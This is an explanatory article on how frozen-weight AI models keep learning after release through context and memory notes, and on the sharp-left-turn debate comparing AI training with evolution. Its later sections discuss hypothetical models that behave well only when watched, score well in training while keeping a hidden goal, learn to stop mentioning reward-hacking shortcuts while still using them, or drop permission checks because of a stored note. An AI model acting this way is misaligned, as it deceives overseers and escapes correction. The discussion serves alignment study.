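# Learning after deployment in frozen-weight AI models, and the comparison with evolution

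## How a model is trained, released and used

Deployment-time learning is any improvement, lasting or temporary, in an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities that arises while the system is in use. Most AI assistants run on a large language model, a program that produces text a small piece at a time. The company that builds the model normally stops changing its internal numbers, called weights, before customers use it. The result is called a frozen-weight model. Such a model can still take part in learning because its output depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights. The subject attracts interest partly because of a comparison with human evolution, in which learning and culture changed people's abilities much faster than natural selection could change their motives.

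In a hypothetical example, a software company installs a coding assistant in March. The assistant is an AI agent, a model that other software connects to tools so that it can read and edit files and run programs with little supervision. In its first week, it updates the version number of the company's product in one file but misses two other files that contain the same number. A programmer points this out, and the assistant writes itself a note. By May it has a few dozen notes on which tests fail for harmless reasons, who must approve changes to the payment code, and where an old fault was found. Jobs that took four attempts in March now take one. The model's developer has changed nothing in that time, and the weights are exactly the same.

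The company in the story is invented, but the other parts are real. GitHub (2026), which hosts code for programmers, gives almost the same note as an example of what its Copilot agents store: the version number must match in the client software, the server and the documentation. The note includes the three file locations as evidence and a reason for keeping it. Claude Code, a coding assistant from Anthropic, saves notes about the user's preferences, corrections, deadlines and decisions, and leaves out anything it could work out again from the code. It loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index of those notes at the start of each conversation.

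Such notes help much more in some settings than in others. In *Stratum* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026), a small model tried to find the source of eight real software faults, three times each. It named the right file in 21 of 24 trials when it had notes from an earlier session, and in 6 of 24 when it had only a search tool. Conditions were nearly ideal, because the notes came from an investigation of the same faults. GitHub found a smaller difference in ordinary work, where programmers accepted 90% of its coding agent's proposed changes with memory switched on and 83% without it.

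The change between March and May is a folder of notes, stored as text files. The developer tested the model before release, when the notes did not yet exist. The company's programmers could have read the notes since then, because Anthropic stores them as plain text that users can read, edit or delete. GitHub instructs its agents to compare each note with the lines of code it cites before relying on it. Neither check repeats the pre-release tests, which might have covered, for instance, whether the model would help somebody write malicious software. What the weights are and how they get their values explains why the developer's tests and the company's notes concern such different things.

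### Weights and the gradient update

A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, that controls how much one unit affects the other. Training sets the weights, which determine how the network responds to any input. The three models that Sehgal and colleagues use in a calculation about storage have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Nobody writes rules into the weights by hand or can tell what a given weight is for by looking at it.

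Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token of program code or documentation is about four characters long. The model then performs a forward pass, in which the tokens enter at the first layer, each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the previous layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next.

Training compares those probabilities with real text. Suppose the text runs "the cat sat on the mat", and the model, given the first five words, assigns a probability of 0.25 to "mat". The loss, which is the measured error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

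L = −ln p

For p = 0.25 the loss is about 1.39. Had the model given "mat" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.69, and a model that was certain of the right answer would have a loss of zero. Calculus then supplies, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little. The collection of all these slopes is the gradient. One gradient update moves every weight a small distance against its own slope:

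new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. After this one update, the model might give "mat" a probability of 0.26, and the loss would fall to 1.35. Training consists of a very large number of these tiny improvements.

In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of ordinary code, and maintains that everything else in training language models is just efficiency. According to *Training loop*, a guide to that program, the code takes a document, runs the forward pass at each position, averages the losses, computes the slopes in a backward pass and updates the weights. The update uses Adam, a refinement of the formula above that adapts the step size for each weight. The program then repeats the process with the next document.

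### From pretraining to release

Developers do this in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they apply the procedure to an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model has broad knowledge but, according to Anthropic's glossary, is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions in internet text are often followed by others.

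Post-training, the second stage, turns this material into an assistant. One method, supervised fine-tuning, is the same next-token training on a smaller collection of examples that the developer has chosen. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The score may come from people's judgements of which answer is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Both stages change the same weights, but the error signal comes from a different source in each. In post-training, the developer uses that signal to shape conduct as well as skill, such as whether the model refuses a dangerous request or admits that it does not know.

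Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freezing step is important but easy to overlook. Because the weights no longer change, evaluators test the same model that the public receives, and their findings hold until the next version.

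Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to keeping the weights and configuration under a given model name unchanged, and to releasing any updated version under a new name. The software around the model can still change, including the filters that screen for unsafe content and the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and such changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. "Frozen" therefore describes only the weights, not the whole AI system, which combines one or more models with an interface, filters, tools and perhaps a memory. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models.

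Developers release new versions at intervals. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the difficulties of changing the weights of a model already in service. Training requires computing equipment and may overwrite old abilities, and each change requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing. Many organisations cannot take on these requirements and risks, so their agents keep the weights they started with.

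### What happens during use

Deployment is the period in which people use the system. When someone types a request, the model runs a forward pass on it. The surrounding software then selects one token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs another forward pass on the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete. Each pass uses all or a large share of the weights, but the system computes no loss or gradient and does not update the weights.

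A model's context is all the text it can draw on in this process, and the context window is the largest amount it can hold. The window covers the instructions, the conversation so far, any files the agent has opened and the answer in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, as distinct from the text on which the model trained. Sehgal and colleagues report that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to a million in four years. A million tokens is roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, but a large software project still does not fit. Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, comes to 6.2 million tokens. An assistant working on it sees only a small part at a time, and much of its success depends on getting the right part into the context.

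When a session ends, its context is discarded. The next session begins with the same weights and an empty context window, unless something loads text into it. The software does this with the assistant's notes, which it stores as files. Text also takes little storage. While reading, a model computes temporary internal values for each token. Based on figures from Sehgal and colleagues, these values take up about 300 kilobytes per token in a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with about four bytes for the token's text.

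The model's behaviour can be written as f(w, c), where w is the weights and c is the context. Training changes w, while deployment holds w constant and varies c. In March the company was using f(w, c₁), where c₁ held a request and some files. In May it was using f(w, c₂), where c₂ also held two months of notes, so the assistant's work had changed although the function had not. The developer's tests before release covered only some contexts that the testers thought of, and these did not include the company's notes. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), on managing risks from AI agents, observes that an agent's behaviour in operation is hard to predict from tests before deployment alone.

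### Capability and disposition

So far "better" has meant that the assistant gets more work done, which is a matter of capability, or what a system is able to do. A system also has a disposition, which is what it tends to do when it could do several things. Disposition includes the goals and limits the system acts on. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and call disposition "propensity".

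An assistant's capability and disposition can each change without the other. Suppose that in March the assistant cannot publish a new version of the company's website because it does not know the procedure, and that by May its notes contain the procedure. Its capability has grown, but if it still asks a programmer for permission before acting, its disposition in this respect has not changed. Now suppose instead that a note in the same folder reads "the team always says yes, no need to ask", and the assistant stops asking. This changes its disposition without changing what it can do.

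*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives a measurable example of the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do. The system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A system that can do this arithmetic perfectly may still take the certain $10, which reveals something about its attitude to risk that no arithmetic test would have found. The same applies to more consequential tendencies: two systems may communicate equally well, though one rarely manipulates people and the other often does, and a test of communication skills would give both the same score.

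The distinction matters for deployment because the developer's work on disposition happens mostly in post-training, by means of gradient updates, and those end at release. Capability can go on growing after that, by four routes:

- A system can learn within its context, by getting better at a task from examples, instructions or results in its current input.
- It can learn through persistent memory, which consists of text or other records that it keeps from one session and reads in later ones.
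- It can learn from other agents, as when GitHub's coding agent uses a convention that the company's code-review agent noticed and stored.
- Or its weights can change again, because the developer, the customer or an automatic process resumes training on what happened during use.

The first three routes do not change the model's weights. Human learning once changed what people could do faster than evolution changed their motives. The question for each route, and for all of them combined, is whether learning after release can similarly change what AI systems can do faster than developers can correct what those systems tend to do.

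## The speed mismatch between evolution and human learning

In 2022, two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, claimed that human abilities outran human motives as part of a larger argument about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* includes the claim in a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI much smarter than people. Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* uses it as the central analogy. Both use human history as their example because it is the only known case in which a search process produced a general intelligence.

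### The argument from evolution

Natural selection makes genes more common when they raise their carriers' inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an individual gets into the next generation, whether by having offspring or by helping relatives have theirs. Apes could not calculate this, but selection gave them drives such as hunger, sexual desire and an aversion to pain. In the environment where those drives evolved, following them usually increased an animal's fitness. A liking for sweet food, for example, led apes to ripe fruit.

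Human abilities then grew much faster than genes could change. In Yudkowsky's rough chronology, the rise of modern humans took about 50,000 years. Farming began only in the last 10,000, and most advanced technology, including modern contraception, came near the end. At 20 years to a generation, farming is about 500 generations old, and the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in 1960, is about three. Soares notes that people reached the Moon without many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

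Human drives have not kept up with human learning. Humans can understand what fitness is and could in principle eat and have sex purely as a means to it, but hardly anyone does. People eat because they are hungry or the food is good, and they invented condoms to have sex without having children. Drives that once raised fitness often no longer do, and selection can correct this only through differences in births and deaths over many generations.

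Soares expects something similar in AI and calls it the "sharp left turn". At some point, a system's capabilities will generalise to situations far outside its training, but its alignment (the match between what it aims at and what its makers want) will not. The system does not need to rewrite itself for this to happen, since people overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

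Yudkowsky argues that abilities should carry over to new environments better than aims because false beliefs lead to failure in any environment. Somebody who wrongly thinks a berry is safe falls ill, and an engineer who gets the physics wrong sees the bridge fall down. But a person who would rather play video games than raise children makes no false prediction, so only the outer loop, natural selection, acts against that preference. This creates a speed mismatch, because the inner loop, the learning that people do during their lives, can change capability much faster than the outer loop can correct disposition. Yudkowsky's case also rests on the argument in *AGI Ruin* that developers have no general way to put particular aims into a system or to check which aims it has acquired.

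### Pope's arithmetic

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates how much faster the inner loop runs. In Pope's account, animals learn throughout their lives, but their learning is lost when they die, and all that remains is a slight change in the mix of genes. Humans pass some of what they learn to the next generation through culture, so their learning can build up. The estimate compares the two routes over one generation:

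- A brain makes at least two updates, or small steps of learning, per second.
- Twenty years contain about 631 million seconds, so one person's brain makes a little over 1.2 billion updates in a generation.
- Natural selection makes one update in the same time.
- If 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns passes into lasting culture, the equivalent of a little over 120,000 updates survives.

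Pope rounds the result and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

These inputs are all assumed. Two updates per second is a deliberately low guess, and the 1 in 10,000 is an illustration. The calculation also treats one learning step in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the learning step is probably worth more, but the two are hard to compare because a generation of selection draws on the births and deaths of a whole population, while the 1.2 billion steps all happen in one person's brain, and many of them go to learning things that everybody else already knows.

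Culture would still be faster under much less favourable assumptions. If only 1 part in a million survived, culture would be about 1,200 times faster, and it would lose its lead only if the surviving share fell to about 1 part in 1.2 billion. I trust Pope's conclusion that culture is faster much more than the estimate of how much faster it is.

Pope and Soares agree that the human jump happened but draw opposite lessons from it. Pope thinks the jump was so large because death had been erasing a billion steps of learning per generation, and culture prevented some of that loss. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable loss to prevent.

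### Measured rates of change

Charles Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared actual rates of change. The sample had 573 rates for technologies in the archaeological record, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses, and 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. Perreault expressed all of them in darwins, a unit of proportional change:

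rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end of a period, and Δt is its length in millions of years. Rates for both technologies and animal bodies look faster over short periods, partly because reversals cancel out over long ones, so they have to be compared over periods of equal length. Over one year, technologies changed about 1.5 times as fast as animal bodies (21,989 darwins against 14,707). Over 1,000 years, they changed 5.7 times as fast, with a typical artefact changing in size by about 42% and a typical animal trait by about 6%.

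Many of the fastest-changing animals live for only months, and a species that breeds as slowly as ours should evolve more slowly. Perreault therefore recalculated the rates per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years and leaving out the fossils. Measured per generation, culture changes roughly 40 times as fast as biological evolution in the fitted model.

Culture appears to change faster than human biology, although a later study found that it only matches the speed of some animals. The evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues tracked pop songs, nineteenth-century novels, medical articles and car models, each over roughly half a century. According to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), these changed at about the same speed as most of a dozen animals, including Darwin's finches. But biologists had studied those animals because they hoped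 to see evolution happen within decades, and Scientific American reports that they may represent the upper limit for living things. The animals also have generations of about a year, and Perreault replied in Inside Science that keeping pace with them means far outpacing a species with generations as long as ours. Leroi agrees that even the slowest-changing objects in the study evolve faster than human biology, and he expects that computers, for which the team had no data, would have changed very fast.

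Factors of 1.5 to 40 are far below 100,000, but Perreault and Pope measure different things. A darwin measures change in size, while Pope counts steps of learning. If a steel arrowhead is as long as the stone one it replaced, measuring length misses the change. Perreault also warns that the data may not represent norms or institutions, and that they probably miss some rapid changes, because archaeologists often cannot tell people who changed their tools quickly from newcomers who brought different ones. Neither figure measures how fast human capability grew relative to human motives, which is what the argument is about. The measurements do support the more modest claim that culture changes faster than genes in a species that breeds as slowly as humans do.

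### What animals already passed on

Pope's explanation assumes that, before human culture, almost nothing that animals learned outlived them. Jan Kulveit, another participant in the debate, considers this somewhere between speculative and wrong, because animals pass on a good deal besides genes. Parents teach, young animals imitate, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams. In some areas of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. Kulveit thinks this looks like ample capacity for copying a parent and, if so, a lack of that capacity cannot be what held other species back.

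Kulveit's alternatives include symbolic language, fire and new forms of cooperation. Language might have worked like a modem on an old telephone line, suddenly letting the same wire carry much more. Pope replied that the older channels give each generation only a fixed head start, whereas human culture accumulates knowledge from one generation to the next. That difference is real, and Kulveit accepts that only humans crossed whatever threshold led to explosive growth, but we can't infer from it what the threshold was.

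The answer affects how much warning anyone could expect before a similar change elsewhere. If the human jump came from people gradually passing on more knowledge, an observer could have followed the increase, but if it came from a single discovery, there might have been little to see beforehand. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay on the debate, takes a lesson from Kulveit: it is hard to be confident about AI's future while people disagree about which innovation mattered in our own past. This uncertainty counts against Pope's claim that the human case can be set aside, but it also makes the human case a weak basis for predicting that AI will change suddenly.

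### Whether humans departed from fitness

Other critics doubt that anything went wrong with human motives. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans are a huge success measured by reproduction, whether or not they ever think about fitness, since there are about 8 billion of them and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell adds that condoms of some kind are at least 5,000 years old, and that if intelligence regularly made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way. Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, calls humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection" in a broad sense of the term.

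Commenters on Cannell's essay replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, not large populations as such. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly lowers the number of offspring that everyone in the species has. The gene will spread to the whole population, even if the species then dies out. By this standard, a couple who could raise five children and choose to have one are acting against their fitness, however many humans there are.

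In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. If fitness were what you cared about, this would be close to the best offer you could get. Soares grants that people love their children, but thinks they would still love them if the children somehow stopped having genomes. Loving one's children is separate from increasing one's genetic fitness, though the two usually went together in the past.

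Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the idea that evolution optimised humans for fitness. On this view, selection produced particular drives that people still have, such as liking sweet food and eating when hungry, so it is misleading to say that the original design failed to carry over.

Much of this disagreement is about how to measure success. Humans have succeeded by population size, but many of them are plainly not trying to maximise the relative frequency of their genes. That kind of success would not reassure an AI developer much because, as one reply to Grace points out, it suggests that AI systems will be good at surviving, which is different from doing what their makers trained them to do.

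Birth rates are more direct evidence about speed. Women worldwide have about 2.3 children each, but in many countries the figure is below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. Selection may eventually correct this, because people who want large families leave more descendants. But that would take many generations, and the incomes, customs and technologies that affect family size can change within one. This is a speed mismatch even if Cannell is right that the outcome so far has been good.

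### Three ingredients and the story of Ev

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, but argues for the same worry on different grounds. Byrnes traces both evolution and scientific progress to three ingredients: generation, which produces and spreads new variations or ideas; selection, which keeps the ones that work; and open-ended accumulation, in which new ones build on those that survived, with no fixed limit.

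Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. They propose ideas, throw out the bad ones and use the good ones to reach further ideas. They select ideas using judgement, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. Natural selection relies entirely on trial and error in the world, while most human progress combines trial and error with judgement.

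Byrnes thinks Pope explains how knowledge spreads but leaves out the other two ingredients. The omission matters because spreading knowledge does not add to it. With all three ingredients, people can also change the conditions they live in, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift. A distribution shift is a change in the situations a learner meets, compared with those in which it acquired its motives. A colder climate can cause one, but humans caused their own by inventing ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. The methods behind these inventions work in any orderly world, but nothing ensured that humans' old drives would suit a world that contained the inventions.

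Byrnes takes natural selection out of the argument with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have high genetic fitness, but cannot make fitness an explicit goal in their minds. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and sensible drives: pain when injured, pleasure in sweet food when hungry, and curiosity so that they explore their surroundings. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and leaves.

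In the story, Evolution returns in 2025. Some humans take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and others take hormones to prevent pregnancy. Many satisfy their interest in new places by exploring imaginary ones on a screen. The story assumes that 5,000 generations is too short for much new evolution, so humans still have the drives she gave them.

In this version, Ev stands for the developer and learning within a human life stands for AI training. The story does not depend on evolution's generations being slow or on whether selection has a target. It also counters the suggestion that the human jump was a single release of stored-up gains. Byrnes is confident that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked on her return, because people would have kept inventing.

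The story cannot show that the surprises would be bad. Byrnes admits that Ev is fictional and that readers can give her any ultimate purpose, including some that would leave her pleased. She also stayed away the entire time, whereas a developer can check on an AI system every day. Byrnes says such supervision "really changes the mental image", though he doubts it will be enough.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean the room a learner has before the outer process corrects it, and treats Ev's absence as slack. The term is useful for comparing cases, since a fast learner with very little slack may never get far from what its designer intended. But it does not settle the dispute because, as a reader of the essay objected, Soares and Yudkowsky would still ask whether people could and would use their chances to correct the system.

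### Five conditions for the predicament

Pope lists what a developer would have to do to repeat evolution's result: build an inner learner whose criterion of success makes no mention of human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Byrnes's account adds accumulation and the learner's effect on its own surroundings. Together they give five conditions, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

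1. A fast inner learner. The learner improves much more quickly than the process that shaped it can respond. People learn from one second to the next, while selection works over generations.
2. Gains that accumulate. What one learner discovers is available to later ones, who build on it. If every generation had to start again, human abilities would have stayed roughly where they were.
3. A selection criterion that omits the outer goal. The learner keeps whatever is true, useful or enjoyable by its own standards. People adopted contraception because it suited their purposes, and its cost in fitness did not count against it.
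4. New situations created by the learner itself. The learner's discoveries take it out of the conditions in which its drives worked well. Drives that led people to ripe fruit now lead them to ice cream, which people invented.
5. No timely correction. The outer process fails to detect the gap between drives and goal, or acts too late to close it. Natural selection was too slow, and Ev was not there.

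## The claim that gradient descent corrects a model at every step

Natural selection was slow to correct human motives, but a single gradient update can change every weight in a model. In several essays from 2023, Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose argue that evolution is therefore a poor guide to AI. Their case about speed comes to this:

1. Gradient descent, the long series of gradient updates that makes up training, adjusts every weight on every batch (the group of examples behind one update). Evolution adjusts a genome once a generation.
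2. No inner learner in AI training runs for billions of steps between one correction and the next.
3. A model's disposition therefore cannot fall far behind its capability.

The two premises are a fairly good description of how models were trained in 2023, but the conclusion follows only if the corrections also affect a model's disposition.

### Pope's three requirements

The second premise rests mostly on Pope's claim that a developer would have to do three things to repeat the human case. The developer would have to build an inner optimiser (a learner with its own criterion of success) that takes no account of human values, give it billions of times the outer process's optimisation power, and leave it unsupervised. In the human case, the inner optimiser is the brain, whose criterion combines accurate prediction with built-in rewards such as the pleasure of eating.

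Pope compares copying this arrangement to using landmines as hubcaps on a car. A manufacturer that did this would have exploding cars, but other manufacturers could learn almost nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

Pope also thinks the arrangement would be bad engineering for a developer who cared only about capability. Researchers have tried training at two levels. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, for example, an outer loop searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly, and an inner loop learns those tasks. The inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, but a later paper reported about the same performance with nearly all of the inner loop's computation removed. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning of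 GPT-4's design and training combined used as much computation as the final training run. On these figures, there was no large reserve of inner learning for something like culture to release.

This is good evidence about the methods that existed when Pope wrote, but it does not show that a large inner loop can never be worthwhile. Developers have since found a worthwhile one in long written reasoning.

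### How much each step can teach

Opponents accept most of the first premise. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent takes in far more information per step than natural selection does. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome takes up about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times the size of the genome, and training computes a slope for each parameter on every batch.

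Yudkowsky and Soares add that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than gradient descent, because selection can try different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a design the developer has already fixed. But they don't dispute that a thousand batches can teach a model much more than a thousand generations can add to genes.

They treat this as a reason to worry. Our ancestors had to look honest and friendly to other people long before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Genes that made people actually care about honesty were a compact way to make them look honest, and selection strongly favours compact solutions. A large model, by contrast, has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound honest in each kind of conversation without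 acquiring a general concern for honesty.

The training text adds to the difficulty. A model learns to predict what people write, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. Similarly, a model could predict and imitate what a loyal friend would say about betrayal without being loyal. They add that most animals did not evolve human friendship either; lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

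Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, appeals to simplicity as well but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that being sincerely helpful is simpler than being helpful while plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training has some preference for simple solutions but think natural selection's preference is much stronger. Neither side measures how strong the preference is. We can therefore infer from the amount of information per step that training can shape a model in fine detail, but not which details it will produce.

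### What shows up in the loss

An update changes a weight only to the extent that the change would affect the loss on the examples in the batch. Suppose a developer wants a coding assistant to ask permission before it publishes anything, and trains it on thousands of tasks in which a reviewer checks every action. An assistant that always asks would fit this training perfectly, and so would one that asks only when somebody is likely to check. Both behave the same way on every training task, so they have the same loss, and more updates on the same kind of task would not change that. If training favours one, it must be for some other reason, such as simplicity.

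The same limit applies to a harmful plan. Belrose says that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick", because everything the network computes is used to calculate the slopes. In *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope apply this to an AI that is secretly planning to kill its user. They claim that gradient descent "will notice this" and make such planning less likely, since updates can dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it to improve performance. Byrnes quotes the passage in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

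"Notice" is a metaphor, and a little calculus makes clear what it stands for. Suppose one component of a network contributes b × g(x) to the output y, where b is a weight and g(x) is how active the component is on input x. The slope for that weight is then:

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y × g(x)

If the component is active during training and makes the output worse, the update shrinks b, as Belrose and Pope expect. If the component makes the output better, the update strengthens it. If it is inactive on every training input, g(x) is zero, so the slope is zero and the update does not change b. A plan that switched on only in circumstances absent from training would fall into this last case.

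Training can still weaken idle circuitry. Many developers use weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero and gradually removes anything that contributes nothing. A plan that is separate from the model's useful work is therefore perhaps the easiest kind for training to remove.

*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* focuses on a harder case, in which the unwanted goal is what makes the model perform well. If a model has a goal unrelated to human welfare and understands that it must score well in training to achieve it, it will try to score well. Updates will improve its planning and its grasp of what the scorers like, because those lower the loss. But the loss creates no pressure to change the model's ultimate goal, since a wide range of goals would lead to the same high score. The scheming and the useful work now rely on the same circuitry, so removing one would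 damage the other.

Pope answers that training tends to produce short circuits. A circuit that needs only half of a network's layers can sit at several depths, while one that needs every layer can sit at only one. More settings of the weights produce the short circuit, so training is more likely to find it. Doing what the scorers reward takes a shorter circuit than holding a different goal, working out that the scorers are an obstacle to it, and then doing what they reward.

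That argument is reasonable for a single forward pass, but it is weaker for a model that reasons in writing, which can spread the extra steps over many tokens. It also applies little to goals that are only slightly wrong, such as wanting approval rather than wanting to be useful. Those goals require no roundabout reasoning, and reviewers' scores would reinforce them directly.

Part of the dispute is about whether anyone understands the weights. Belrose calls neural networks "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change everything inside them, which nobody can do with a brain. Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, replies that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them, and that research into closing it is slow. Pope answers that the white-box argument has almost nothing to do with such research. Gradient descent can compute which way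 to move a weight without anyone knowing what the weight does.

Pope is right about this, and Byrnes suggests that both sides could agree on the facts and stop using the term. It might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". Anyone with the weights can still train it to write "banana", but only if they know that is what they want. If developers cannot tell from a model's behaviour that its disposition is wrong, they have no error from which to calculate a correction, and understanding the weights would be one of the few ways left to find out.

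### Long reasoning between updates

The second premise now holds up less well than the first. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning on hard problems. The model may write many thousands of tokens with its weights unchanged, trying approaches and dropping those that fail, before it receives a score.

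In an online discussion of Pope's argument, one participant asked whether this development should have revived the comparison with evolution. The participant suggested that very long chains of thought on hard problems come close to meeting all three of Pope's requirements. The model uses the chain to work towards solving a problem, and the criterion of success may have nothing to do with human values. A great deal of work happens inside the chain for each update outside it, and the chain can finish without any intervention.

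The reply gave two differences between training and evolution. Training can act on what the chain contains as well as on whether the answer was right, whereas evolution cannot write what an organism saw or thought into its offspring's genes. A model also keeps what it learned in pretraining after each chain, including its representations of human values, instead of going back to random weights. Later training can draw on that knowledge, while a newborn animal has to start learning again with only what its genes supply.

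Both differences are real, though the first depends on how the developer sets up the training. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, and the update for each attempt is proportional to:

(score − average score) × the sum, over all tokens written, of ∂ ln p/∂w

Here p is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. Suppose it makes four attempts and only one succeeds. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The update makes every token of the successful attempt more likely, with a multiplier of 0.75, and every token of the three failures less likely, with a multiplier of −0.25. The contents of the reasoning therefore affect the update, which they could not do in evolution. But all the tokens in one attempt share a single multiplier, so if the successful attempt included a forbidden shortcut, the update reinforces the shortcut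 along with the sound steps.

A score of this kind also contains very little information. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.25, that word provides two bits the model had failed to predict, so a page of 1,000 such words provides 2,000 bits. A mark of right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long the attempt was. Pretraining therefore supports the contrast with evolution much better than this sort of reinforcement learning, which resembles natural selection in producing only a brief result after a long stretch of activity.

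A developer can do better by scoring the reasoning itself, for instance by having a second model read it and penalise forbidden shortcuts. The person who wrote the reply had this in mind, but training against what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts while still using them, which makes the text a less reliable record. The same person also expected developers to move away from readable reasoning, because human language is not the best medium for every problem. That would remove the text this scoring depends on.

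Reasoning episodes still involve fewer steps than the 1.2 billion updates that Pope assigned to a brain over a generation. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* estimates that Llama 3.1 405B performs about 500 operations in sequence for each token, from 126 layers with roughly four operations each. A chain of 100,000 tokens would then involve about 50 million operations. Counted in tokens, the chain is 12,000 times shorter than the brain's total. The comparison is rough, because neither operations nor tokens are learning steps and episodes can be longer than this. It does suggest that reasoning models have moved training part of the way towards the human case. The work done inside an episode is also largely lost when the episode ends, apart from its effect on the update, much as an animal's learning was lost at death before culture.

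### Whether disposition keeps pace

Gradient updates change a model's capabilities and dispositions at the same time, because both depend on the same weights. In this sense, the critics are right that training has no speed mismatch like the human one. If a model finishes training with bad dispositions, the likely reason is that the updates pushed them in the wrong direction or did not affect them, not that the updates were too infrequent.

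Frequent updates help when somebody has spotted a problem. In one online exchange, a sceptic objected that running the same crude process more often does not make it more precise, and that developers still cannot tell which values they have put in. A defender of gradient descent's advantages over evolution replied that if AI systems began to commit murders, developers could add a large set of situations to the training data in which the right response is not to murder anyone. A breeder with murderous animals would have to wait dozens of generations for suitable mutations to appear and spread, and those mutations might compete with others the breeder wanted.

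The two positions concern different failures. Quick retraining, which had no equivalent in evolution, is a great advantage when an AI's bad behaviour is visible and not immediately disastrous, but it comes too late when the behaviour is invisible until it is disastrous.

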